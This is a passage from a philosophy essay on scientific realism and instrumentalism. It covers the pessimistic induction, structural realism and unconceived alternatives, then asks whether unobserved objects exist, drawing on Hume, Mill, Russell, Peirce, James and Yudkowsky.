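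Stein (1989), in *Yes, but... Some Skeptical Remarks on Realism and Anti-Realism*, doubts that this answer explains anything. He compares it to the claim that grass looks green because it has the very quality we experience when we see it. We see grass because light affects our eyes and nerves, and adding that the grass "really" has the quality doesn't help us understand how. Similarly, a physicist can explain the bright spot by describing how waves reinforce each other, and saying that her description is true adds nothing. A realist can accept this, because anyone who explains the spot by waves already believes in waves. An agnostic can't give that explanation as her own, so she has to leave the theory's success unexplained. Stein points out that all explanations stop somewhere, since whatever principles science takes as most basic will have no further explanation.

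### Successful theories that scientists gave up

Physicists no longer believe in the kind of ether that Fresnel described. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, used cases like this one to attack the link between success and truth. He argued that many theories were once successful although, by present standards, their central terms refer to nothing, and he claimed that for every successful past theory whose terms do refer, we could find half a dozen whose terms do not. Philosophers have developed his examples into the pessimistic induction, the argument that since most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, ours probably are too.

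Caloric, an invisible fluid that many scientists once identified with heat, is another example. Newton's formula for the speed of sound gives about 280 metres per second in freezing air, but sound travels at about 331. In 1816 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the caloric theory to explain the difference. In his account, a sound wave compresses the air, which releases caloric. This warms the air and makes it springier. His corrected formula gives almost the right speed.

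Laudan also attacked premise 2. Chemists in the eighteenth century largely gave up the atomic theory because it worked so badly, and for some thirty years geologists had little success with Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move. Both theories were about real things. A realist can fairly reply that the early atomic theory was right that atoms exist but wrong about most of their properties, so it wasn't even roughly true. But then the existence of atoms isn't enough to explain why later atomic theories succeeded.

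The pessimistic induction has its own problem with base rates, as the philosopher Peter Lewis pointed out in 2001. Suppose Laudan was right that six out of seven successful theories of the past were false. Even if true theories always succeeded and false ones did so only 5% of the time, we would expect this result if about 0.8% of past candidates were true. So his figure might show only that past scientists had few true theories to choose from. A realist can add that scientists now have better candidates, but she needs an argument for this other than the theories' success.

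Some realists shorten Laudan's list by counting only theories from mature sciences that made novel predictions. This excludes, among others, the theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. The shorter list weakens the induction considerably, because a handful of cases can't establish that most successful theories are false. But Fresnel's theory stays on the list, because its prediction of the bright spot is one of the best examples of a novel prediction.

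Stein questions whether the ether belongs on the list. Nothing has all the properties that nineteenth-century physicists attributed to the ether, or all those they attributed to atoms. Ordinary bodies exchange momentum with the electromagnetic field, much as some earlier theories said they did with the ether. Perhaps the main reason we say that atoms exist and the ether doesn't is that textbooks kept the word "atom" and dropped the word "ether". But a realist who uses this argument must admit that a successful theory can be badly wrong about the things it describes.

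### Believing in the parts that did the work

A realist might believe only the parts of a theory that produced its successes. Laplace's formula for the speed of sound depends on air warming when a sound wave compresses it too quickly for the heat to escape. Physicists still believe this. They have given up Laplace's belief that heat is a fluid, but his formula doesn't depend on it.

It is hard to identify the working parts of a theory before later scientists have decided which ones to keep. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who showed that light is an electromagnetic wave, wrote in his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* that energy travelling between two bodies must exist in some medium between them. He would surely have counted that medium, the ether, among the working parts of his theory, so a realist who followed his judgment would have believed in it.

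Maxwell showed better judgment about the details of the ether. According to Stein, Maxwell first developed his theory with detailed mechanical models of the ether, which he regarded only as aids. He later replaced them with general laws of motion that didn't specify how the ether worked. Physicists eventually abandoned the mechanical ether but kept those laws. So scientists can sometimes, but not always, tell which parts of their own theories are speculative.

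In *How to Remain (Reasonably) Optimistic*, Worrall takes up Laudan's challenge about the ether. In 1989 he had introduced structural realism, the view that we should believe a successful theory's account of the structure of the world, which its equations express, but not its account of the nature of the things that have this structure.

His main case is a pair of equations that Fresnel found for light reflected from a surface such as glass. Let *i* be the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and *r* the corresponding angle for the ray inside the glass. Ignoring signs, the height of the reflected wave as a fraction of the incoming one is:

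sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*) for light vibrating parallel to the surface

tan(*i* − *r*) / tan(*i* + *r*) for light vibrating at right angles to that direction

When light strikes ordinary glass at about 56 degrees, it continues inside at about 34 degrees. The two angles add up to 90 degrees, whose tangent is infinite, so the second fraction is zero. The glass reflects about 15% of the light that vibrates parallel to its surface and none of the other kind. This is why polarized sunglasses, which block one direction of vibration, reduce glare.

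Fresnel thought his equations described movements of the ether. In Maxwell's fully developed theory, the same equations describe changes in electric and magnetic fields. Worrall, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, concludes that Maxwell's theory kept more of Fresnel's theory than its successful predictions, but not all of it. On his account, Fresnel succeeded because he was right about the structure of light, though wrong about its nature.

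Fresnel's case is unusually favourable, since his equations survived intact. More often an old equation survives only as an approximation, as Newton's laws do for objects that move much more slowly than light. Structural realists can accept approximate structure, but then they need to explain how close an approximation has to be.

A more serious objection goes back to the mathematician Max Newman, who raised it against Bertrand Russell in 1928. If you say only that some things stand in *some* relation with a certain structure, you have said almost nothing about them. You can take any seven pebbles and list pairs of them so that the pairs have the same pattern as the family tree of seven people. From the pattern, you learn only how many pebbles there are. To say more, a structural realist has to specify that the relations are real, such as causal ones, and she then believes something about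 the nature of things as well as their structure.

### Theories that nobody had thought of

Kyle Stanford drew a different lesson from the history of science. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that their evidence supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. He called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. It matters because scientists often choose a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they have considered.

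One of Stanford's examples is heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin suggested that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, it never occurred to Darwin that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material.

Stanford's argument makes the base-rate problem worse. If nobody has thought of the true theory, the share of true theories among the candidates is zero, however successful the candidates are. Scientists later took the alternatives he cites seriously, so these alternatives are harder to dismiss than those that philosophers invent, such as a law of gravity that changes just beyond the reach of our instruments.

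Realists reply that there are many more scientists today than in Darwin's time and that they have much better evidence, so they are less likely to miss a good alternative. Realists can also point to claims that don't depend on having the whole theory right. Perrin found that several very different kinds of experiment gave roughly the same estimate of the number of molecules in a given amount of gas. That agreement would be a strange coincidence if there were no molecules, and it is hard to imagine another explanation for it. It is much easier to imagine an alternative theory of what molecules are made of.

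Stanford himself now accepts some claims of this sort. In 2015 he argued that "atoms exist" is probably true, as Psillos (2022) recounts in *Re-inflating the Realism-Instrumentalism Controversy*. Stanford still expects future theories to differ from ours as deeply as ours differ from past ones.

### How far do realists and instrumentalists differ?

Stein thinks the dispute between realists and instrumentalists largely disappears when both sides state their views carefully. Physicists use theories for more than calculating the results of experiments, which is the only use some instrumentalists recognize. They also use quantum theory to work out the density of aluminium, and they use existing theories as clues in the search for better ones. Stein can find "no difference that makes a difference" between an instrumentalist who recognizes all these uses and a sensible realist. If a realist's methods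 lead to good predictions, the instrumentalist can adopt them for that reason.

Stein also gives examples of scientists who suffered from holding either view too rigidly. The physicist Lord Kelvin never fully accepted Maxwell's theory because he couldn't find a mechanical model of the ether. Henri Poincaré, an instrumentalist, regarded the ether as a fiction and so didn't take seriously the idea that charged particles could exchange momentum with it. Yet he treated the particles as real, which Stein finds odd, since an instrumentalist has no reason to regard one unobservable thing as more real than another.

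Psillos insists that the two views are rivals. Realists agree that theories are useful tools but deny that they are *nothing but* tools. He borrows an example from Putnam about two pieces of uranium, each too small to explode by itself. If we relied only on the observation that nothing has ever happened when people put two such rocks together, we would expect nothing to happen this time. But atomic theory implies that the pieces will explode if they are large enough together and meet fast enough. Psillos argues that we have no good explanation of why this inference is reliable unless the theory's claims about atoms are true.

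An instrumentalist can still trust the inference because of the theory's success elsewhere, and she will stay as far away from the rocks as the realist does. They differ only in what they believe about the atoms. Psillos accepts that this difference becomes very small if the instrumentalist stops denying that unobservable things exist and waits to see which of them survive future changes in science. He regards this view as more or less a very cautious realism.

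Realists and anti-realists both accept that predictive success is a reason to use a theory. Psillos holds that the usefulness of theories follows from realism, because a theory that is right about hidden causes will also be right about their effects. Dupre points out that anti-realists take care to distinguish themselves from people who reject science. A constructive empiricist may be agnostic about whether viruses exist, but she can accept that vaccinated people fall ill less often and get vaccinated for that reason. She and the realist expect the same observable results from each choice, so neither has a practical advantage.

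Some realists think true theories have a practical advantage when scientists combine them. If two theories are true, everything that follows from them together is also true. But two theories could each be empirically adequate and still give a false prediction when combined. For example, one might imply that a crystal contains a certain unobservable substance, and the other that anything containing this substance glows near a magnet. Neither theory alone implies that the crystal will glow, so we might have good evidence for each and still be surprised if the crystal stayed dark. Van Fraassen can reply that scientists test combinations too, and accept only those that work. Magnus and Callender add that combining our best theories isn't always safe. General relativity and quantum theory are both extremely successful, but they make conflicting assumptions about space and time, so they can't both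 be entirely true. Realists usually claim only that such theories are roughly true, and two roughly true theories can also give a false prediction when combined.

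## Does the success of belief in lasting objects show that they exist unseen?

People who disagree about whether electrons exist usually agree that a ball behind a screen does, because anyone who looked behind the screen would see it. But nobody is looking while the ball is hidden, so we can ask what reason we have to think it is there.

A third observer in the ball experiment might believe that the ball stops existing as soon as the screen covers it. She would expect a new ball exactly like the first to come into existence on the far side whenever a lasting ball would have rolled out there, and no ball to appear whenever a lasting ball would have got stuck. She would therefore forecast 95% and 5% in the same trials as the observer who believes in lasting balls, and would have the same average loss, 0.199.

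More trials won't help us decide between the lasting ball and the vanishing one. By Bayes's rule, each result multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under them. Here every result is equally probable under both, so the ratio is always 1. Someone who begins by thinking that the lasting ball is ten times as likely as the vanishing one will still think so after a million trials.

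Most hypotheses about vanishing balls predict much less accurately than the third observer's. An observer who expected hidden balls to vanish for good would wrongly predict that nothing comes out. One who expected new balls to appear at random moments would do much worse than the observer who tracks position and speed. The third observer's hypothesis fits what happens because she copies all its predictions from the belief in lasting balls. If someone lifts the screen after one second and finds a slow ball 20 centimetres along, the third observer adds that balls exist whenever somebody can see them. If the table stands on a scale and the reading stays the same while the ball is hidden, she adds that scales behave as though the ball were there.

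To make her forecasts, she has to do the same calculations as her rival and remember the results while she sees nothing. So predicting well requires a variable in the observer's memory that lasts while the ball is hidden, but this doesn't show that the ball lasts too. The chicks raised among teleporting objects also kept track of objects they couldn't see, though these were never where the chicks expected.

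### Hume and the porter

In *Of scepticism with regard to the senses*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume asked what causes us to believe that objects continue to exist when we don't perceive them. He thought it was pointless to ask whether they do, since nobody can help believing that they do.

Hume argued that the belief that objects exist unseen can't come from the senses, because they would have to keep operating after they had stopped. He looked for its source in two features of what we perceive, constancy and coherence. His bed, table and books show constancy because they look the same when he shuts his eyes and opens them again. His fire shows coherence. When he comes back to his room after an hour, it has burned down, but only as much as he has often watched fires burn down in that time.

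Hume says that almost every moment brings something he can explain only by supposing that things existed while he wasn't perceiving them. In his example, he is sitting in his room, facing the fire, when he hears a door turn on its hinges behind him. He has only ever known that noise to come from a moving door, so it contradicts all his experience unless the door still exists. A porter then comes in with a letter from a friend two hundred leagues away. The porter couldn't have reached an upstairs room unless the stairs were still there, and the letter couldn't have arrived without the ferries and the land and sea between the two friends.

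Hume denies that this is ordinary reasoning from effects to causes. Suppose he has heard the door creak 100 times and seen it move 60 of those times, because he was facing away for the other 40. If he believes that the door also moved those 40 times, he believes in more regularity than he has observed, and a habit formed by experience can't justify that. He thinks the imagination supplies the extra regularity, because once it has started to find a pattern it keeps going, like a galley that glides on after the rowers have stopped.

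A statistician might object that the other 40 occasions are missing data, not exceptions, and that the sensible way to estimate how often the door moves when it creaks is to use the 60 occasions when somebody was looking. Anyone would in fact do this, but it assumes that the door was either moving or still on the other 40, which is the point in dispute.

Hume has a more general argument against inferring objects from perceptions. We learn that one thing causes another by observing the two together. We never observe a perception together with an unperceived object, so we can never learn that such objects cause our perceptions. This argument would also rule out many inferences besides the one to hidden doors, including the inference to molecules, since nobody has observed a molecule apart from its effects. Yet scientists regularly infer causes they have never observed, because those causes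 would explain what they have observed. Anyone who thinks Perrin had good evidence for molecules has to reject Hume's restriction, and can then hope to infer the door in the same way.

Hume predicted that an hour after reading his doubts about the external world, the reader would again be sure that it exists.

### Mill's possible sensations

John Stuart Mill tried to keep the belief in lasting objects without the mystery of what they do when nobody perceives them. In 1865 he proposed that matter consists of "permanent possibilities of sensation". When he leaves some paper on a table and goes into another room, he still believes the paper is there. On his account, this means he believes he would see it if he went back.

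In the passages that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Mill calls such possibilities "conditional certainties", to distinguish them from vague possibilities that experience gives us no reason to count on. According to Mill, people think there must be something more because they give a group of possible sensations its own name, such as "paper", and then come to think the name stands for a separate thing.

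For the screen, this means that a slow ball is 40 centimetres along after two seconds if and only if someone who lifted the screen at that moment would see it there. The believer in lasting balls and the believer in vanishing ones both accept that she would, so on Mill's view they have nothing left to disagree about.

But why would she see a ball if she lifted the screen? The ordinary answer is that a ball is there. Mill can't give this answer, because on his view "a ball is there" only means that she would see one. He can say that our sensations follow laws, and that this is one of them. Explanations have to stop somewhere, but this one stops very early. Suppose the hidden ball knocks over a hidden bottle and water runs out from under the screen. Mill has to say that an unrealized possibility of seeing a ball helped cause the actual sight of water. He was willing to speak of causes in this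 way, but it is strange to say that something merely possible has actual effects.

The possibilities are also hard to state. Someone who lifted the screen would see the ball only if the light was on, her eyes were working and nobody had put up a mirror. These conditions involve lamps, eyes and mirrors, which Mill would have to replace with further possible sensations, and those would have conditions of their own. W. V. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, attacked the general idea behind such projects, that each meaningful statement is equivalent to one built from terms for immediate experience. He thought we test groups of beliefs, rather than single beliefs, against experience. If so, no list of sensations belongs to "the ball is behind the screen" alone.

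### Russell's hungry cat

Bertrand Russell took up the question in *The Existence of Matter*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He starts from sense-data, his term for the colours, shapes and sensations of hardness that a person is directly aware of, and asks whether they are signs of anything else.

Russell notes that ten people around a dinner table all seeing the same tablecloth doesn't prove that it exists unseen, because this argument assumes that the other people exist. He knows about them only because he sees and hears them, so if he doubts the tablecloth, he should doubt them too, and he has to find evidence in his own experience.

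Russell's example is a cat that appears in one part of a room and later in another. If the cat exists when he isn't looking, it walked across. If it is only a set of sense-data, it was never anywhere he didn't see it, so it must have come into existence in the second place. A cat that eats in the morning and is out of sight all day also comes back hungry, and it would be even stranger if its hunger grew as fast while it didn't exist as while it did. He adds that patches of colour can't be hungry at all.

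The last point is a good objection to the view that the cat is only patches of colour, but not to the view that a real, hungry cat exists only when somebody sees it. Russell's only argument against the second view is that the cat gets hungrier while nobody sees it. The vanishing hypothesis can account for this too, if we add that the cat reappears as hungry as it would have been if it had existed all along.

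Russell accepts that no logical absurdity follows from supposing that life is a dream, but he argues that the ordinary belief in lasting objects is simpler. If a cat exists while unseen, we need only the rule that it gets hungrier as the hours pass after a meal. If it doesn't, we need that rule to work out how hungry the cat would have been, and another rule for when cats vanish and return. He adds that belief in lasting objects is instinctive, and that we should give up an instinctive belief only if it clashes with others. He concludes that objects probably do exist unseen, but admits that the argument is "less strong than we could wish".

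### Is the simpler hypothesis more likely to be true?

Akaike's theorem gives scientists a reason to expect better predictions from simpler models, but it can't help Russell, because the two hypotheses about the cat make the same predictions. If simplicity favours the hypothesis that the cat exists unseen, it has to do so directly, rather than through better predictions.

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives one account of how this success might show that objects exist unseen. We can measure the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest message that states it. There are 2¹⁰⁰ messages of 100 bits, so if we share our confidence among them, each gets very little. On this approach, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting probability. Suppose it takes 20 more bits to say that things vanish when nobody can see them. The hypothesis that the ball lasts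 then starts out about a million times as likely as the hypothesis that it vanishes, and since no observation favours either, that ratio stays the same.

The theory that the ball vanishes when unseen may need more than twenty bits, because its defender has to say what counts as seeing. If two people stand on opposite sides of the screen and only one can see the ball, she must decide whether it exists for both. She also has to decide whether cats and cameras count as seeing it, and whether a person does who is facing the ball but not paying attention to it.

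One difficulty is deciding what to count. The vanishing hypothesis needs more laws but fewer things, since it leaves the space behind the screen empty. Yudkowsky thinks only laws should count, and compares a theory to a computer program. A program that simulates a billion galaxies needs more memory than one that simulates a single galaxy, but it need not be longer. He adds that the universe has repeatedly turned out to be bigger than people thought, which counts against treating theories with more things as less likely. One commenter on the essay agrees that memory should count less than laws, but isn't convinced that it should count for nothing.

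The length of a message also depends on the language. Suppose a language has a short word, "vall", for a ball that exists only while someone can see it. A speaker could state the vanishing hypothesis as briefly as we state ours, and would need extra words to describe a ball that lasts. We could answer that "vall" is an unnatural word. That seems right, but it means we had a view about which things are natural before we measured any messages.

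There is a mathematical argument that anyone must eventually prefer simple hypotheses. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 100 rival hypotheses can have a probability of 1% or more, and at most a million can have a probability of one in a million or more. Since hypotheses can be arbitrarily long, all those beyond some length must have tiny probabilities. But someone can still give a particular long hypothesis a higher probability than a shorter one, so the argument can't show that she is wrong to prefer the vanishing ball.

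We also can't appeal to simplicity's past success. People have looked behind many screens and found things where the simple hypothesis predicted they would be. The vanishing hypothesis predicts the same observations, because under it things exist whenever somebody looks.

The best defence of simplicity is that nobody can predict anything without it. The hypothesis that balls roll out from behind screens until midnight tonight and turn into pigeons after that fits every past observation as well as the ordinary view does. Someone who expects a ball tomorrow has set this hypothesis aside because it singles out one midnight for no reason. The hypothesis that objects vanish when nobody is looking has the same fault, because it gives no reason for singling out those moments. It would be odd to dismiss the first hypothesis for this and take the second seriously.

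An instrumentalist can reply that the cases differ, because she can check tomorrow whether she was right to ignore the pigeons but can never check whether she was right about the hidden ball. She can consistently use simplicity to choose predictions and have no opinion about the rest. But she expects simplicity to be a good guide wherever she will be able to check, and it is hard to see why it should stop being one exactly where she can't. Believing in the lasting ball seems more reasonable to me than it does to her, though no experiment could settle the question.

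Quine would not have accepted the choice between truth and convenience. In the same paper, he calls physical objects "posits", things we bring in to organise our experience, and says that in this respect they are comparable to Homer's gods. He still believes in physical objects and not in the gods, and considers it a scientific error to believe otherwise, because physical objects have proved much better at organising what we experience.

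Although this sounds like instrumentalism, and Quine said that his arguments led towards pragmatism, he didn't think that calling something a posit made it less real. He thought we can find out what exists only by building the best overall theory we can, and that simplicity is part of what makes a theory good. On this view, anyone who asks whether the objects in that theory *really* exist is asking for a standard that nobody has. A sceptic will answer that this standard isn't reliable just because we have no better one. Quine could agree, but still ask what the sceptic proposes to believe instead.

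### Dogs, trees and trogs

Some philosophers raise a doubt about things in full view that is similar to the doubt about whether a ball exists when hidden. Suppose you are looking at a dog in front of a tree. You could in principle see the scene as containing a single object, a "trog", made up of the dog and the tree trunk. We need some reason to think that the world contains dogs and trees and not trogs.

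Alvin Goldman and Robert Osborne have argued that the way perception works gives us no such reason. Gładziejewski sets out their case, then replies to it, in *Un-debunking ordinary objects with the help of predictive processing*. In 1987 Goldman pointed to the visual system's rules for grouping patches that are close together, look alike or continue a line. He later added evidence that people have an early-developing mechanism for tracking whatever holds together, has clear edges and moves along a continuous path. Osborne noted in 2016 that the flat image on the retina is compatible with infinitely many three-dimensional scenes, and that the brain uses quick shortcuts to choose between them.

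These are debunking arguments, which are meant to undermine a belief by showing that we would have it whether or not it was true. One such argument is that if we see dogs because of the visual system's grouping rules, we would see them even if there were no such objects.

Gładziejewski replies that Goldman and Osborne show only that the brain constructs what we see. A mapmaker also constructs a map, and the map may be accurate. To debunk the belief in dogs, one would have to show that the grouping rules are a bad guide to what exists. Some evidence suggests that they are a good guide. For instance, the rule about continuing lines matches how edges run in photographs of natural scenes.

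His positive argument uses predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts its model of the world to reduce the errors. It can reduce them by finding common causes. If a brown patch, a furry texture and an outline keep moving together, a brain that attributes them all to one object can predict each from the others. It can also test this guess by acting, since pushing a single object should move all its features at once.

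A calculation shows why a trog would do badly. Suppose a viewer watches two patches, each moving left or right every second with equal probability. If she takes them for parts of one object, she is 95% confident they will move the same way. If she takes them for two objects, she predicts each separately. The table gives her average logarithmic loss per second in two cases. In the first, the patches are a dog's head and tail, which move the same way 95% of the time. In the second, they are the dog's head and the trunk of a young tree swaying in the wind, which move independently.

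| What the patches are | Loss if she assumes one object | Loss if she assumes two |
|---|---|---|
| Dog's head and tail | 0.892 | 1.386 |
| Dog's head and tree trunk | 2.217 | 1.386 |

Treating the dog as one object saves her about half a unit every second, while believing in the trog adds 0.83. A visual system that learned from its errors would come to see dogs and trees.

Gładziejewski considers a subtler rival, a viewer who sees a collection of arbitrary rabbit parts where we see a rabbit. One part might consist of an ear, the right eye and the tip of the tail. He answers that a model that posits a single cause is simpler, and so should predict better. To predict as well as we do, the viewer would also have to represent that all these parts move together, and then she would in effect be representing a rabbit.

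From this he concludes that a brain can keep its errors low only if the structure of its model matches that of the causes. The match is never perfect, because some error always remains, and it covers only what our senses can detect. But he thinks that within those limits, when we see dogs, we are seeing what is there.

Gładziejewski says his argument is conditional on predictive processing, which remains controversial, and on reading that theory as being about representations, which some of its supporters reject. He thinks other theories of perception could support parts of the argument. The argument also requires the brain's starting assumptions to respond to evidence. He cites experiments in which people revised even the assumption that light comes from above, but the chicks didn't revise theirs about hidden objects. In a footnote, he suggests that in such cases the learning could have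 happened through natural selection, which would help his argument only if the ancestral world was like ours.

The claim that low error *requires* a matching structure is too strong, because the networks that predicted orbits almost perfectly had very low error on one kind of data without the right laws. The claim is more plausible for an animal that can walk around things, push them and pick them up, because a wrong grouping is then much more likely to cause errors. Even so, Gładziejewski allows that several quite different ways of dividing up the world might all predict well, and that human brains might be stuck with one of them.

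He also sets aside the old question of whether atoms arranged in the shape of a chair compose a chair. Some philosophers hold that they don't, and that only the atoms exist. The sensations would be the same either way, so a brain that minimised its prediction errors would represent a chair in both cases.

Gładziejewski's argument doesn't rule out the vanishing ball either. It defeats the trog because belief in trogs leads to bad predictions, but belief in vanishing balls doesn't. The idea of a common cause may still help. Suppose the ball that goes behind the screen has a scratch, and the ball that comes out has one exactly like it. A ball that lasted would have carried the scratch with it, but if the ball vanished, nothing behind the screen connects the two scratches. We then have to accept either that the match has no cause, or that the first ball acts on the second across several seconds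 in which neither exists. Most people would find this a much better reason for believing in the hidden ball than the number of words it takes to describe it. But it assumes that such matches have causes, and that those causes don't act across gaps in time.

### Is truth just what works?

If two hypotheses will always work equally well, it may be a mistake to ask which is true. Pragmatists explain truth by how beliefs work in practice, and their two best-known accounts differ on the hidden ball.

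C. S. Peirce defined truth as the opinion that all investigators are destined to reach, and the real as what that opinion represents. In an 1878 passage that Gładziejewski quotes, he wrote that investigators may start with opposed views, but that inquiry carries them "by a force outside of themselves" to the same conclusion. So for Peirce, reality doesn't depend on what any particular person thinks, although it is tied to what inquirers would finally agree on.

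In the same essay, Peirce imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and burns up before anything has pressed against it. He asked whether it would be false to call this diamond soft. He answered that it wouldn't, because nothing observable depended on it and we could choose how to talk. He later took this back and held that the diamond was hard because it *would* have resisted a scratch. The later view is more believable, but it doesn't distinguish the lasting ball from the vanishing one, because on both hypotheses the same thing would happen if someone looked. Peirce could say only that inquirers would end up agreeing on the lasting ball. If they did so because that hypothesis was simpler, its simplicity would have helped to make it true.

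William James cared more about what a belief does for the person who has it. In *Pragmatism* (1907), he described truth as what is expedient in our thinking, in the long run and on the whole. He imagined someone lost and starving in the woods who finds what looks like a cow path. If she thinks it leads to a house and follows it, she saves herself. For James, her idea is true because it leads her to the house. He knew that we never check most of our beliefs, and compared them to banknotes, which people accept on credit as long as someone could exchange them for something solid. Similarly, until the hidden ball rolls out, we accept on credit that it exists.

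Russell objected in 1908 that it is often much harder to find out whether a belief is useful than whether it is true. He thought it easier to discover whether popes have always been infallible than to work out all the effects of believing that they have. James's test also leads to a regress. To find out whether a belief is true, he has to find out whether its effects are good, but "its effects are good" is another belief, which he would have to test in the same way. Russell later added that belief in Santa Claus works very well, so James should say that "Santa Claus exists" is true even though Santa Claus does not exist.

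James called this kind of objection a slander. He had always said that a true idea must agree with reality, and he offered his account as an explanation of what that agreement is. On his account, a belief must also fit with other beliefs and with everything that happens later. Belief in Santa Claus makes children happy in December, but it fails when a child stays up to watch for him and nobody comes. This is a fair defence against the Santa Claus example but a weaker one against the regress, because James still has to explain what makes it true that a belief worked.

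If truth is predictive success in particular, Santa Claus is not a counterexample, because belief in him predicts badly. But the two hypotheses about the ball would both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. The obvious reply is to deny that they really conflict.

### Verificationism and the spaceship

Verificationism is the view that the meaning of a statement lies in the observations that would show it to be true or false. The logical positivists defended it in the 1920s and 1930s. If it is correct, "the ball lasts" and "the ball vanishes but everything happens as if it had lasted" mean the same thing.

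The view still has defenders on LessWrong, the online forum where Yudkowsky's essays appear. Some of them avoid the words "true", "real" and "exists". They say that we have models of past observations, some of which predict later observations better than others, and that positing a world behind the models only leads to pointless arguments. Their critics ask why we should expect models that worked in the past to keep working if there is no world that they are about. The defenders answer that prediction has been reliable so far, and that relying on this is no more circular than the realist's belief in a predictable universe. They have a point, since a realist who says that the world obeys laws also has to assume that the laws won't change. But she can at least say what the past and future observations have in common.

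Yudkowsky's main example against verificationism relies on the accelerating expansion of the universe, which will one day put some regions too far away for any signal from them to reach us. Suppose someone sends a ship full of colonists towards one of these regions at nearly the speed of light. By the time they arrive and settle, no message from them could ever get back. Yudkowsky asks whether we should think the ship stops existing when it passes beyond our reach.

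He thinks the answer is plainly no, and in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* he explains why this doesn't let us believe in any invisible thing we like. We believe certain laws of physics because they are the simplest we have found that fit what we observe. Those laws imply that the ship continues to exist, so believing in this *implied* invisible requires no evidence beyond the evidence for the laws. Someone who said that a monster ate the ship just after it passed out of reach would need separate evidence for this *additional* invisible, because the laws don't imply it, and she could never get any.

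This distinction is useful because it means we don't have to decide about each unseen thing separately, but it doesn't avoid the problem about simplicity. Someone could believe that the laws hold only within our reach. Her laws would fit every observation she will ever make, and they wouldn't imply that the ship lasts. Yudkowsky rejects such laws because they are more complicated, so his argument is only as good as the case for taking simplicity as a sign of truth.

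In the ship example, unlike the ball example, a person may have to act on her belief. Suppose she is deciding whether to pay for the voyage, and she cares about the colonists for their own sake. The voyage may be worth paying for if they will live long and happy lives out of our reach, but if they will cease to exist on the way, she would be paying to send them to their deaths. Both beliefs lead her to expect the same experiences, yet she has a very strong reason to care which is true.

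Several commenters on the essay were unconvinced. One wrote that he expected exactly the same experiences as Yudkowsky whether or not anything existed out of reach, and saw no point in arguing about it. Another held that existence is a relation between things, so a particle stops existing *for us* when it can no longer affect us. A third answered them with the example of a sealed box that will torture someone for fifty years and then destroy every trace of what happened. Nobody outside could ever detect the torture, but he still thought it mattered whether it took place. He also pointed out that a person can't interact with her future self any more than with the colonists, since she has to do anything that affects either of them beforehand.

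A verificationist can give a better answer than the commenters did by saying that a statement is meaningful if *somebody* could check it. The colonists can check that they are still alive. This gives the right answer about the ship and the box, but it depends on the existence of other observers. If the meaning of "the colonists are alive" depended only on her own observations, she couldn't appeal to theirs. Once she accepts observations she could never know about, it is not clear why she should reject unobserved balls.

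Her answer also doesn't cover a ship with nobody on board. Yudkowsky first makes his point about a single photon, a particle of light, that travels into empty space, where no one will be able to check on it.

### Facts that left no trace

Claims about the past raise the same problem. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky considers the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. No one will ever be able to test this. He says the claim is still meaningful, and false, because the particles could have been arranged that way but weren't.

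Yudkowsky also offers his own test of whether a claim is about our universe. The claim must concern things we could reach by following causes and effects, in either direction, from ourselves. We can't receive anything from the ship once it is out of reach, but we could have seen the shipyard that produced it. We are connected to the centre of the Sun in the same way. Some readers objected that causes and effects may belong only to our descriptions, because we need them to predict what happens when we intervene, and a being that already knew everything would have no use for them. If they are right, Yudkowsky has explained well how we can talk about unseen things, but he hasn't shown what the universe is made of.

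The cake is easy to dismiss because it is so improbable, but other claims about the past are harder to dismiss. Suppose a Roman family ate a bowl of olives one evening without counting them. The number of olives was either odd or even. Nothing physicists know favours one answer, and very probably no trace remains from which we could work it out.

Peirce saw this difficulty. He raised the cases of the forgotten details of history and the lost books of the ancients, and replied that we can't be sure any given question would stay unanswered if people investigated for long enough. Not long before he wrote, nobody had expected to learn what the stars are made of. His reply is good advice for historians, but it doesn't help with the olives. If no investigation, however long, would settle whether the number of olives was odd, then on Peirce's account it is neither true that it was odd nor true that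 it was even.

James's comparison of beliefs to banknotes has the same problem, because nobody will ever be able to verify this claim about the olives. A pragmatist or a verificationist could say that the claim is about what would have happened if someone had counted the olives before the family ate them. That gives the right result, but it requires a fact about what the count would have been, and the natural explanation of that fact is the number of olives in the bowl.
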